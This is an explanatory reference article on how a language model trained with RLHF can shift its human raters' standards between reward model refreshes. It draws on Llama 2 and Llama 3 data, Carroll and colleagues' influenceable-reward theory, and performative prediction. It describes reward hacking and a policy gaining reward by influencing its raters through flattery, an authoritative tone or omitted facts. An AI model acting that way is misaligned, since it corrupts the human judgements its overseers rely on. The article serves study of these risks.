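# How a language model can shift its human raters' standards between reward model refreshes

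## How reward models are refreshed, and what it means for raters to drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. The raters, who are usually paid, can spend weeks or months judging one family of models while the developer keeps changing it. A rater who has read thousands of a model's answers may start to treat that model's habits as the mark of a good answer. The next round of labels would then partly record the model's effect on the rater, and training on those labels would feed that effect back into the model.

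The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt from the current model. The usual name for the model in this role is the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing answers.
2. A rater reads both answers and picks the better one. This is a *pairwise comparison*: it puts the answers in order and gives neither of them a score.
3. The developer fits a second model, the *reward model*, to many such comparisons. Its output is a number that predicts how well raters would like a given answer.
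4. The developer trains the policy against the reward model. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Raters take part only in the second step. After that, the reward model scores answers in their place, including far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers with scores $R(x,y_0)$ and $R(x,y_1)$, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the probability that a rater picks $y_0$ as

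$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0))}$$

If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the probability that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice, which here is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 otherwise.

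The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.73. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the offset of raw reward scores as arbitrary and recommends subtracting the mean. Under the formula, an answer that scores 1 point lower still wins about 27% of the time even if raters' standards stay the same, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that a rater's standards have changed.

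### Why developers collect new labels

A reward model is trained on labelled answers from the policy as it was at the time of labelling. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Reward models are least reliable at high scores, because the original labels cover few answers that good. Wolf and his co-authors describe the result as a policy whose answers lie outside the reward model's data. Developers limit this movement by penalising distance from the starting policy. In *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on its chat model of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) subtract $\beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_0)$ from the reward, where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They report that the penalty reduces reward hacking, by which they mean high scores from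 the reward model alongside low scores from human evaluators.

Length is the classic example of a feature that goes along with quality until the policy can produce it at will. In an experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), training a small model against a frozen reward raised its mean answer length from 574 tokens (word fragments) to 1,480, while the human-approved examples averaged 532. Refitting the reward during training suppressed the growth. That reward came from example answers rather than from raters' comparisons, but the mechanism is the same.

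Developers *refresh* a reward model by collecting new labels, usually on the current policy's answers, and refitting it. For Llama 2, raters wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, picked one, and marked how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The labels arrived weekly in 14 batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, about 1.4 million in all. Meta used them to build five successive versions of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy's answers shift, so they gathered fresh comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning.

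*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, raters compared answers from the newest models, and could also rewrite the preferred answer or prompt the model to improve it. Meta fitted the reward model to all the labels gathered so far and used it to pick the best of about 10 to 30 sampled answers for further fine-tuning. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, mainly using the most recent batches.

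The best recent record, also from Meta, is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which follows the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The team refitted its reward models to dated batches of labels a few weeks apart. In a textbook failure, the reward model built on user traffic scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, where 50 to 65% was normal, but depth of engagement in a live test fell by 2.9%. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

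Other developers have shortened the feedback loop or removed people from it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes monitoring answer length throughout training and recalibrating the reward model as soon as the policy starts to exploit it, after fixes made in advance had often failed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks for new kinds of reward hacking during training and writes penalties for them, without new human labels. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers has become a standard part of training since DeepSeek-R1. Rater drift does not affect the result of an automatic check such as a unit test.

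In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical labelling contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says developers want labels on outputs from their own current models. He also says that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. The question of rater drift applies to whatever share is still human.

### What can change between two refreshes

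Suppose the labels at the sixth refresh favour confident answers more than the labels at the first did. The raters may have changed, but so may several other things.

The model's answers are the obvious candidate for the cause of rater drift. Between the first and last Llama 2 batches, the mean answer grew from 159 tokens to 259, and Meta moved raters from simple prompts to complex ones. Over the same period, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" verdicts rose sharply. Touvron and colleagues attribute this rise to better models, because two good answers are hard to tell apart. That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with another explanation, that raters had grown used to the model's style and so might have seen less difference between answers.

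Raters' instructions change too. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines mostly constant but revised them after emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12. For Llama 3, Meta gave raters systematic feedback on their work. Lambert describes the first weeks of a contract as a calibration period when buyer and vendor are still settling what they want, so some movement in raters' standards is intended at that stage.

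Meta kept adding raters during the Llama 2 project, while those already on it became faster with practice. A late batch therefore mixes ratings from newcomers with ratings from people who had already spent weeks reading the model's answers. An average over the batch hides the difference between the two groups, which is what one would want to see.

Random inconsistency among raters is large enough to hide substantial changes. When three raters judged the same Llama 2 comparisons for evaluation, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model before and after training it on pairs where three raters had agreed. Its accuracy barely changed when measured against a single rater's labels, from 59.01% to 59.02%, but rose from 66.84% to 70.86% when measured against unanimous labels. Since noise in the single-rater labels can hide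 a four-point improvement, it can presumably also hide a modest drift in raters' standards.

The remaining factor is the raters' *standards*, meaning what they count as good and how much weight they give each quality. The *CharacterFlywheel* data show how hard it is to infer these standards from ordinary records. The September 2024 reward model matched raters' choices on 72.5% of comparisons in its own batch, but on only 56 to 58% in the three later batches. On comparisons made during live chats, the figure was 50 to 51%, which is about chance. Either a change in the answers or a change in the raters would produce the drop between batches.

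Nie and colleagues lean towards the view that their raters were stable. Their December model, fitted to all the batches together, scored 74.2% on the September batch, and they take the lack of conflict between batches as a sign that steady guidelines kept the labels consistent. I think this is weak evidence against drift.

A single reward model can fit ratings made under two different standards if the September answers look different from the December ones, because it can score each style by the standard raters applied to it at the time. A conflict would show up only if raters judged the same or very similar answers in both months.

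### Drift as a difference from what would have happened

*Policy-induced drift* is the difference between a rater's standards after exposure to the policy's answers and the standards she would have held on the same date without that exposure. A before-and-after comparison measures the total change in her standards, whatever the cause. If a rater gives a confident tone a weight of 0.2 in January and 0.8 in June, but new instructions and other reading alone would have brought her to 0.5, the change is 0.6 and the drift is 0.3. Drift can also occur with no visible change. For example, she might have grown wary of confident answers by June if steady contact with them had not kept her at 0.2.

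Nobody can observe the same rater both with and without exposure to the policy's answers. Developers can only approximate the case they don't observe, for instance by using comparable people who have not read those answers, or by having raters judge the same anchor items again at each refresh.

Under this definition, drift can be good or bad. A rater who starts checking every claim after catching the policy in a hundred confident errors has drifted, probably for the better. The definition also excludes some of the policy's indirect effects. When Meta revised its guidelines after the emoji spike, the policy's behaviour changed how raters judged, but it did so through the developer's instructions, which a rater who had never seen the model would also have received.

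A label in favour of a worse answer need not involve drift at all. Imagine a confident answer containing a small error, and a hedged answer that is slightly better because it avoids the error. Let the rater's score be accuracy plus 0.2 times confidence. The confident answer has accuracy 2 and confidence 3, for a score of 2.6. The hedged one has accuracy 3 and confidence 1, for a score of 3.2. With these invented numbers, Bradley-Terry gives the following:

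| Case | Confident answer | Hedged answer | Chance of picking the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standards | 2.6 | 3.2 | 65% |
| Misjudgement: the rater misses the error and takes the confident answer's accuracy as 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Leniency shift: the rater adds 1 to every score | 3.6 | 4.2 | 65% |
| Weight shift: the weight on confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 35% |

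A *misjudgement* is a wrong verdict from a rater whose standards have not changed. If someone points out the error, she goes back to favouring the hedged answer. After a *weight shift*, the same correction has no effect, because she already knew about the error and now cares more about the tone. The labels look alike in both cases, so distinguishing them requires more evidence, such as asking raters separately which answer is more accurate. Misjudgements can also accumulate in one direction without any change in standards, because training favours whatever earns good labels, including errors that raters tend to miss.

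A *leniency shift* raises or lowers all of a rater's scores equally, so it does not affect pairwise comparisons. It can still distort other labels. For example, Llama 2's safety raters also recorded whether each answer was safe, and a more lenient rater would move pairs from "both unsafe" to "both safe" without changing any preferences.

A shift in the weight raters give to different qualities passes into the reward model, and how strongly depends on how the developer uses the labels. Fitting to every batch so far, as Meta did for Llama 3, dilutes the newest labels with older ones. Direct preference optimisation on the latest batches gives the newest labels nearly full influence. Meta also discarded close calls, training only on pairs where the rater had marked the winner "better" or "significantly better". A small weight shift flips the most verdicts among close calls, so the filter probably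 removes some of the damage. But the same raters decide which calls are close, and a rater who has come to care a great deal about confidence will mark the confident answer "significantly better", so the pair will pass the filter.

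## The formal theory of preferences that a system can change

Existing methods for training on human feedback assume that a person's preferences are one fixed function and try to estimate it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment, so that the agent's actions can change the person who evaluates them. Their small, invented examples show why new labels might fail to correct a drift that has already happened, but can't show how often raters drift.

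### A model in which the judge can change

An ordinary MDP has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds the person's *cognitive state*, written $\theta$. Formally it is a tuple $M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can reach.
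- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step.

In labelling, an action is an answer and $\theta$ is the rater's condition when she reads it. An ordinary MDP gives each step one score, but here the same rater can give the hedged answer from the earlier example 3.2 in January and 3.8 in June, so someone has to choose which score to train on.

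Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ as what the best available reward-learning method would output if run on the person in her current condition. Such methods pick up moods, biases and beliefs along with preferences, so $\theta$ is broader than a rater's standards. If a rater comes to believe that the model rarely makes mistakes and stops checking, her $\theta$ changes even if she wants exactly what she wanted before. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count this as a change of preference, but they doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly. Their results therefore concern what labels record, and cover some kinds of misjudgement as well as drift.

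Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total score that a policy $\pi$ can expect over $H$ steps if one fixed cognitive state $\theta$ supplies every score, whatever the person turns into along the way. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher total:

$$V_\theta(\pi^*) = \max_\pi V_\theta(\pi)$$

If no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. The person's possible selves disagree about what the system should do, so the developer has to choose a rule for ranking whole histories $\xi$ of states, cognitive states and actions, which Carroll and colleagues call $U(\xi)$.

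Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it does not avoid the choice of $U$. This proposal is usually read as scoring each step by the person's cognitive state at that step, which is itself one contestable choice of $U$. Any other reading leaves the choice open. They also prove that once $U$ is fixed, an ordinary MDP whose state includes the history can express the same goal. The new notation therefore adds no mathematical power, but it makes explicit a decision that developers otherwise make without noticing.

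To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of her path through cognitive states:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This is the same comparison as in the definition of policy-induced drift. It does not depend on intent, so even a policy that acts at random counts as influencing a person if its actions happen to change them. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence when every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

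Inaction is hard to define here because a rater has to rate something. The baseline could be a person who does no labelling, one who labels human-written answers, or one who labels another company's model, and each gives a different figure for the drift. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty in their news feed example, where they count serving ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

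### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Bob scores the conspiracy content −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. For doing nothing, we can borrow the values of +10 in the natural state and −100 in the influenced state from a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical.

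Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, and Bob starts in his natural state. The number of steps in the sum is the *horizon*.

| Horizon | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Influencing Bob gives the system a higher total reward from the third step on. The natural Bob objects once, giving a reward of $-100$, and the influenced Bob then gives $100$ at every step. Over $H$ steps, the total is $100(H-2)$ with influence and $10H$ without it, so the gap grows with $H$.

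Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back to the first state. If the average score per step after the influence beats the best average available without it, by any fixed margin, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. (Bob himself falls outside the theorem, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.)

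A defender of this objective could say that the example's numbers were chosen to make it look bad. If the natural Bob minded becoming a conspiracy theorist permanently, he would score the first exposure far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and this escalation has no natural stopping point. Adding the scores up also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists have long disputed. The assumption is equally doubtful for raters. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently a rater picks the better one, so a rater who grows more decisive would count for more, whether or not the verdict matters more to her.

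Shortening the planning horizon doesn't always prevent unwanted influence. In the news example, users score clickbait highly at first and then become disillusioned with the feed, so a system that plans only one step ahead serves it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. In another constructed case, influence is possible from horizon 2 but advantageous only from horizon 6 to horizon 15.

Another of their examples shows the difference between scores and comparisons. A person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first state, and 25 and 20 in her second. She prefers inaction in both states, but a system that maximises the running total of her scores will still influence her, because she scores both options 20 points higher once she has changed. This is a leniency shift, which leaves pairwise comparisons unchanged. Comparisons would not protect against the change in Bob's case, where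 the order of the two options reverses.

### What new labels can and cannot undo

One precaution is to score everything by the person's starting preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because the best policy is then to do nothing. But if he starts out influenced, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he returns to his natural state by chance, to influence him again, against his wishes at that moment. This is *lock-in*, in which the system keeps a person's preferences where they are and the person then endorses them.

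Carroll and colleagues add that retraining the reward model from time to time may not be enough to fix this. If someone asks Bob again after he has been influenced, he will repeat that he wants the content. The retrained reward model would then rate the content as the old one did, and a developer who compared the two would see stable preferences and healthy agreement.

They work this out more fully for a system that makes a new plan at every step, each time treating the person's current preferences as if they would last. That is a fair sketch of a developer who refits the reward model and then trains against it until the next refresh. The result depends on how the person feels after the change:

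- If Bob is natural, the system leaves him alone. If he is influenced, it keeps him influenced.
- Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that sticks to his first wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, at −10 a step by his new lights. A system that replans stops encouraging him as soon as he is unhappy.
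- With the news feed, a system that replans serves clickbait to new users and switches to news once they are disillusioned.

So new labels correct the changes that people regret and preserve the ones they have come to like. A rater who grows sick of a model's verbal tic will mark it down at the next refresh, but one who has come to hear it as a sign of competence will mark it up, and her labels won't show that the preference is new.

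It is unclear how far this applies to paid raters. Carroll and colleagues say only that retraining may fail, and Bob is an extreme case because one exposure converts him completely and he is the only rater. Labelling teams take on new people, as Meta's did throughout the Llama 2 project, and a single rater with Bob's natural preferences would object strongly. Bob also recovers after one step without conspiracy content. The theory cannot predict whether a rater's old standards would return after a month away from the model, because the transition rule $T$ is an input to it.

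### Eight objectives and the ways to refresh

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of $U$, each of which specifies whose judgement should count. A developer also decides this, usually without saying so, by choosing which labels to keep and whom to ask for new ones.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Nearest labelling practice | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$ | Keep the first labels | Lock-in; can also make the person miserable later |
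| Real-time reward | The person at each step, $R_{\theta_t}$ | Relabel with the same raters at each refresh | Pays for turning the person into a more generous judge |
| Final reward | The person at the end, $R_{\theta_H}$ | Rely on the latest raters' standards alone | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | Estimate what unexposed raters would say | Rejects improvements that the system brought about |
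| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence ruled out | None in ordinary use | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step, with no later steps counted | Rate each answer by itself | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct, $R_{\theta^*}$ | Use the developer's own reference labels | Somebody has to choose, and may choose badly |
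| ParetoUD | All reachable cognitive states, each with a veto | Accept only changes that every group of raters likes | Often nothing passes |

The third column is an interpretation. Carroll and colleagues themselves place standard RLHF for language models under two of these headings, final reward and myopic reward, and caution that all such matches rest on simplifications.

They chose final reward because a rater judges an answer after reading it. The policy can therefore raise its score by influencing her within that one answer, through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. In Bob's case, influence yields more reward even at a horizon of 1, with 100 for the conspiracy theory against 10 for doing nothing, because he gives his score after the content has changed him. But this influence happens within a single answer, whereas drift across refreshes takes weeks or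 months. Over that longer span, a developer who fully applied final reward would have the newest raters judge all the old pairs again. Training mainly on recent batches, as Meta did in one stage of Llama 3, only approximates this.

Keeping the first labels only loosely matches initial reward, because $R_{\theta_0}$ contains the first raters' judgment of every possible answer, including those the policy hasn't yet learned to write. A real reward model from January was trained only on January's answers, so once the policy starts writing different answers, the model is no longer a good record even of January's standards. Lock-in also differs here because the raters may have left the project, in which case the frozen standard continues to shape the users instead.

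Relabelling with the same raters resembles real-time reward, since they judge each batch of answers by the standards they hold at the time. Pooling all the batches keeps those judgments but applies a blend of them to new answers, and none of the eight objectives describes such a blend. The larger mismatch is that real-time reward is summed over time, while each round of training maximises only the current reward model's score. Bob's incentive therefore doesn't carry over automatically. The next section covers whether repeated rounds recreate it.

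For the natural shifts objective, Carroll and colleagues weight each cognitive state by its probability without the system:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

We can sample from that distribution by asking raters who haven't been exposed to the policy, but they are different people and also lack practice at rating. They need to give their verdicts in June, so January's labels can't replace theirs.

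Even a perfect estimate wouldn't solve the problem. Derek's natural self wants to be a poet, so optimizing the objective would still push him into a life he will hate. Users who have never seen clickbait still want to click on it. Similarly, unexposed raters may like a mannerism that experienced raters have learned to see through, and a developer who trusts only the unexposed group will bring it back.

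ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that its expected total $V_\theta$ is at least as high as that of inaction for every reachable cognitive state:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one such that no other passing policy is better for some cognitive states and worse for none. Suppose the hedged answer is the status quo for the rater whose weight on confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Replacing it with the confident answer that has the small error lowers the score by 0.6 under her old standards and raises it by 0.6 under her new ones, so the replacement fails under the old standards. An answer as accurate as the hedged one and as confident as the other raises the score from 3.2 to 3.6 under her old standards and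 from 3.8 to 5.4 under her new ones. It passes, and nobody has to decide which standards are right.

That is an attractive property for a refresh, and a developer could approximate it by asking both experienced and unexposed raters. But the test is cautious. In Bob's case and several of the others, only doing nothing passes, and the test gives a developer no way to choose between two styles when old and new standards disagree about them.

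### When a changed standard is a better one

Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's, with the same rewards and transitions. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudges, but once she has energy she does, even for future occasions when she will be tired again. Plenty of people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone cannot identify which influence is good. Judging influence on raters therefore requires other information, and the two obvious sources are what the labels are for and how the raters' standards changed.

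*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of labels that developers tend to conflate. Under the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under the *evidence* model, raters supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Under the *authority* model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not the designers agree.

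Real projects have treated raters' judgments differently. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT, its 2022 model, to its researchers' own preferences, and it tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads the first approach as extension and the second as evidence.

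In the earlier example, the rater came to give a confident tone four times the weight she used to. Under extension, this change is an error unless the designers have moved the same way, and they may overrule her. They can catch it by comparing her labels with reference labels of their own. But the designers read the model's answers too, and if their taste has moved along with hers, the reference labels they write in June will match her drifted ones.

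If the labels are evidence about facts, whether a shift in a rater's standards is an improvement depends on the model. Suppose its confident answers used to be right no more often than its hedged ones, but are now right much more often. A rater who relies more on confidence will then make fewer factual mistakes. If confidence is still unrelated to accuracy, the same shift makes her judgments less accurate. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by testing the model on questions with known answers.

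A rater's labels are useful evidence about a community only if she still resembles the people the developer cares about or can still predict what they would prefer. A rater who has read thousands of the model's answers is a poor guide to what a first-time user would prefer, even if she can defend her taste well. But if most users read the model's answers every day and have come to like what she likes, she represents them and a rater new to the model doesn't.

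Authority is the hardest case. A representative body may change its mind, and designers who accept its authority can't discount the new verdict merely because it is new. But that authority depends on the body being a fair sample of the public and independent of the designers. Coyne argues that designers undermine this independence when they choose raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples, or override raters who stray. A policy that the designers built seems to undermine it too if it has reshaped the raters' taste, though Coyne does not discuss this case.

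Coyne advises choosing the model separately for each quality. Tone mostly calls for extension, because there is no fact to discover and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. A medication dose calls for evidence about facts, and offensiveness for evidence about community standards. Deciding whether to take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. The same rater can therefore drift into error on tone and improve on medicine in the same week. Asking only which answer is better mixes the two changes, so a developer who wants to correct the first and keep the second needs separate labels for tone and medicine.

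Coyne points out that a vague request to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whether to report company policy, community opinion or their own view. A new rater might begin by guessing what the company wants and, after some months, start giving her own view. Her labels would then change even though neither her standards nor the company's had changed.

A change in preferences can also be judged by the process that produced it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes counts against permanently freezing the first labels, because that blocks good learning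 as well as bad drift.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change happened, and two people can arrive at the same taste in very different ways. It matters whether the person steered the process and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. A change in a paid rater's taste falls somewhere between legitimate and illegitimate. Nobody coerces her, and she can leave. But she doesn't choose what she reads, she probably didn't take the job to change her taste, and she may not notice it changing.

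*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes working criteria for telling learning from distortion. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. It is also not distortion if the AI helps her put into words a value she already held, or if the change comes from friends, therapy or other parts of her life.

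These criteria suit conversations, in which people give reasons. A pairwise label is just a click, so a developer who wanted to apply the criteria would have to ask raters to explain their choices. The criteria also depend partly on the person's own endorsement, which is a problem because Bob, once influenced, may also feel that his views are authentically his. Only the requirement of actual reflection distinguishes him from someone who has learned something, and reflection is harder to verify than approval.

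The clearest candidate for a good change is a rater learning from the model to spot real mistakes. For example, a rater who judges programming answers might learn to recognise a certain kind of bug from the model's explanations. This might raise her chance of choosing the hedged answer from 40% to 65%, while her weight on confidence stays at 0.2. She has corrected a misjudgement without any drift in her standards. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, this still counts as influence because the policy changed her $\theta$. The natural shifts objective would discard what she learned, since unexposed raters still miss the bug.

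To tell the experienced rater apart from one whose weights have shifted, the developer can show the bug to unexposed raters. If they then switch to the hedged answer, the disagreement was about facts and the experienced rater was right. If they understand the bug and still disagree with her, the difference lies in standards, and the developer must again ask what the labels are for. The explanation of the bug should come from a person or an automatic test, because the model could persuade the unexposed raters for the wrong reasons.

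Even this rater may have learned selectively. The mistakes a model can explain to her are likely to be ones it has mostly stopped making, and she gets no such help with the ones it still makes. Her labels could become more accurate overall while she judges the current policy's remaining faults more leniently than those of its predecessors.

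## What happens when influenced labels are fed back round after round

The incentive to influence Bob came from adding up his scores over many steps. A round of ordinary training optimizes only against the current reward model, so it doesn't create that incentive. Influence can still build up over several rounds, because the people who supply the new labels have been reading the old policy's answers.

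### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse models that alter the data on which developers later refit them. One of their examples is a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\phi$ for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the data that appear once the model is in use, and $\ell(z;\phi)$ for its error on a data point $z$. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it brings about is as low as any model can achieve on its own data:

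$$\phi_{PO} = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\, \ell(z;\phi)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about:

$$\phi_{PS} = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\phi)$$

Ordinary refitting compares candidate models on fixed data, and so does the test for a stable model, which is one where a further refit returns the same parameters. Finding the optimal model requires accounting for how each candidate would change the data. A developer who refits repeatedly can therefore reach a stable model without ever finding the optimal one.

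A simplified version of their coin example, with numbers filled in, shows the gap. A coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\phi$, and the model predicts $0.5 + \phi$. A developer who starts at $\phi = 0$ sees 70% heads and refits $\phi$ to 0.2. That moves the coin to 74%, so the next refits give 0.24 and then 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25. There the model predicts 75% heads, which matches the coin, and its mean squared error is 0.1875. At $\phi = 1/3$ the model predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its error is slightly lower, at 0.183, because the more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

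"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. By that measure, a reward model that made raters' verdicts more predictable would score better, whatever it did to their standards. The stable point also doesn't recover what the raters would have wanted without the influence.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data move per unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the error's slope can change. Without this condition, refitting can fail to settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive refits alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

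They also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general. To find the optimum, a developer has to learn how different models shift the data. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* that this requires deploying models and observing how the data changes. For labelling, the developer would have to expose raters to several policies and measure how each one changes them.

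Missing labels make convergence even harder. A bank, for example, sees repayments only on the loans it grants. Valdrighi and Valera (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine the convergence guarantee. Raters likewise judge only the answers selected for them.

Wolf and colleagues place repeated RLHF in this framework because each new reward model changes the answers that raters label next. They don't expect convergence to be guaranteed, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy trained against it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reaches a compatible result for methods that train directly on comparisons. With aggressive updates and data drawn mostly from the current model, training can oscillate if preferences are circular and can collapse to extreme solutions if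 they are strongly ordered. In both analyses, these problems come from changes in the answers being labeled. Rater drift adds a second change, because raters also come to judge the same answer differently.

### A small model of a drifting rater

The following model is an illustration invented for this reference. It comes from none of these papers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

A rater scores an answer as $s + wc$, where $s$ is its substance, $c$ is how confident its style is, and $w$ is the weight she gives to style. Training turns that weight into behaviour: the policy writes with style level $gw$, so $g$ measures how strongly it responds to what the labels reward. Reading those answers then changes her weight before the next refresh:

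$$w_{\text{next}} = (1-r)\,w + r\,(w_0 + b\,g\,w)$$

Here $w_0$ is the weight she would hold without the policy. The number $b$ measures how exposure affects her. She warms to the style if $b$ is positive and tires of it if $b$ is negative. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the adjustment she makes between one refresh and the next. The table starts from $w_0 = 0.2$, $g = 1$ and $r = 0.5$.

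| Case | Her weight at the first four refreshes | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| She warms to the style ($b = 0.5$) | 0.2, 0.25, 0.2875, 0.3156 | 0.4 |
| Same, but the developer never refits the reward model | 0.2, 0.25, 0.275, 0.2875 | 0.3 |
| Same, but the developer refits to all batches pooled | 0.2, 0.25, 0.281, 0.302 | 0.4 |
| Same, but newcomers replace a fifth of the team before each refresh (team average) | 0.2, 0.24, 0.264, 0.278 | 0.3 |
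| She tires of the style ($b = -0.5$) | 0.2, 0.15, 0.1375, 0.1344 | 0.133 |
| She warms to it more strongly ($b = 1$) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Nowhere |

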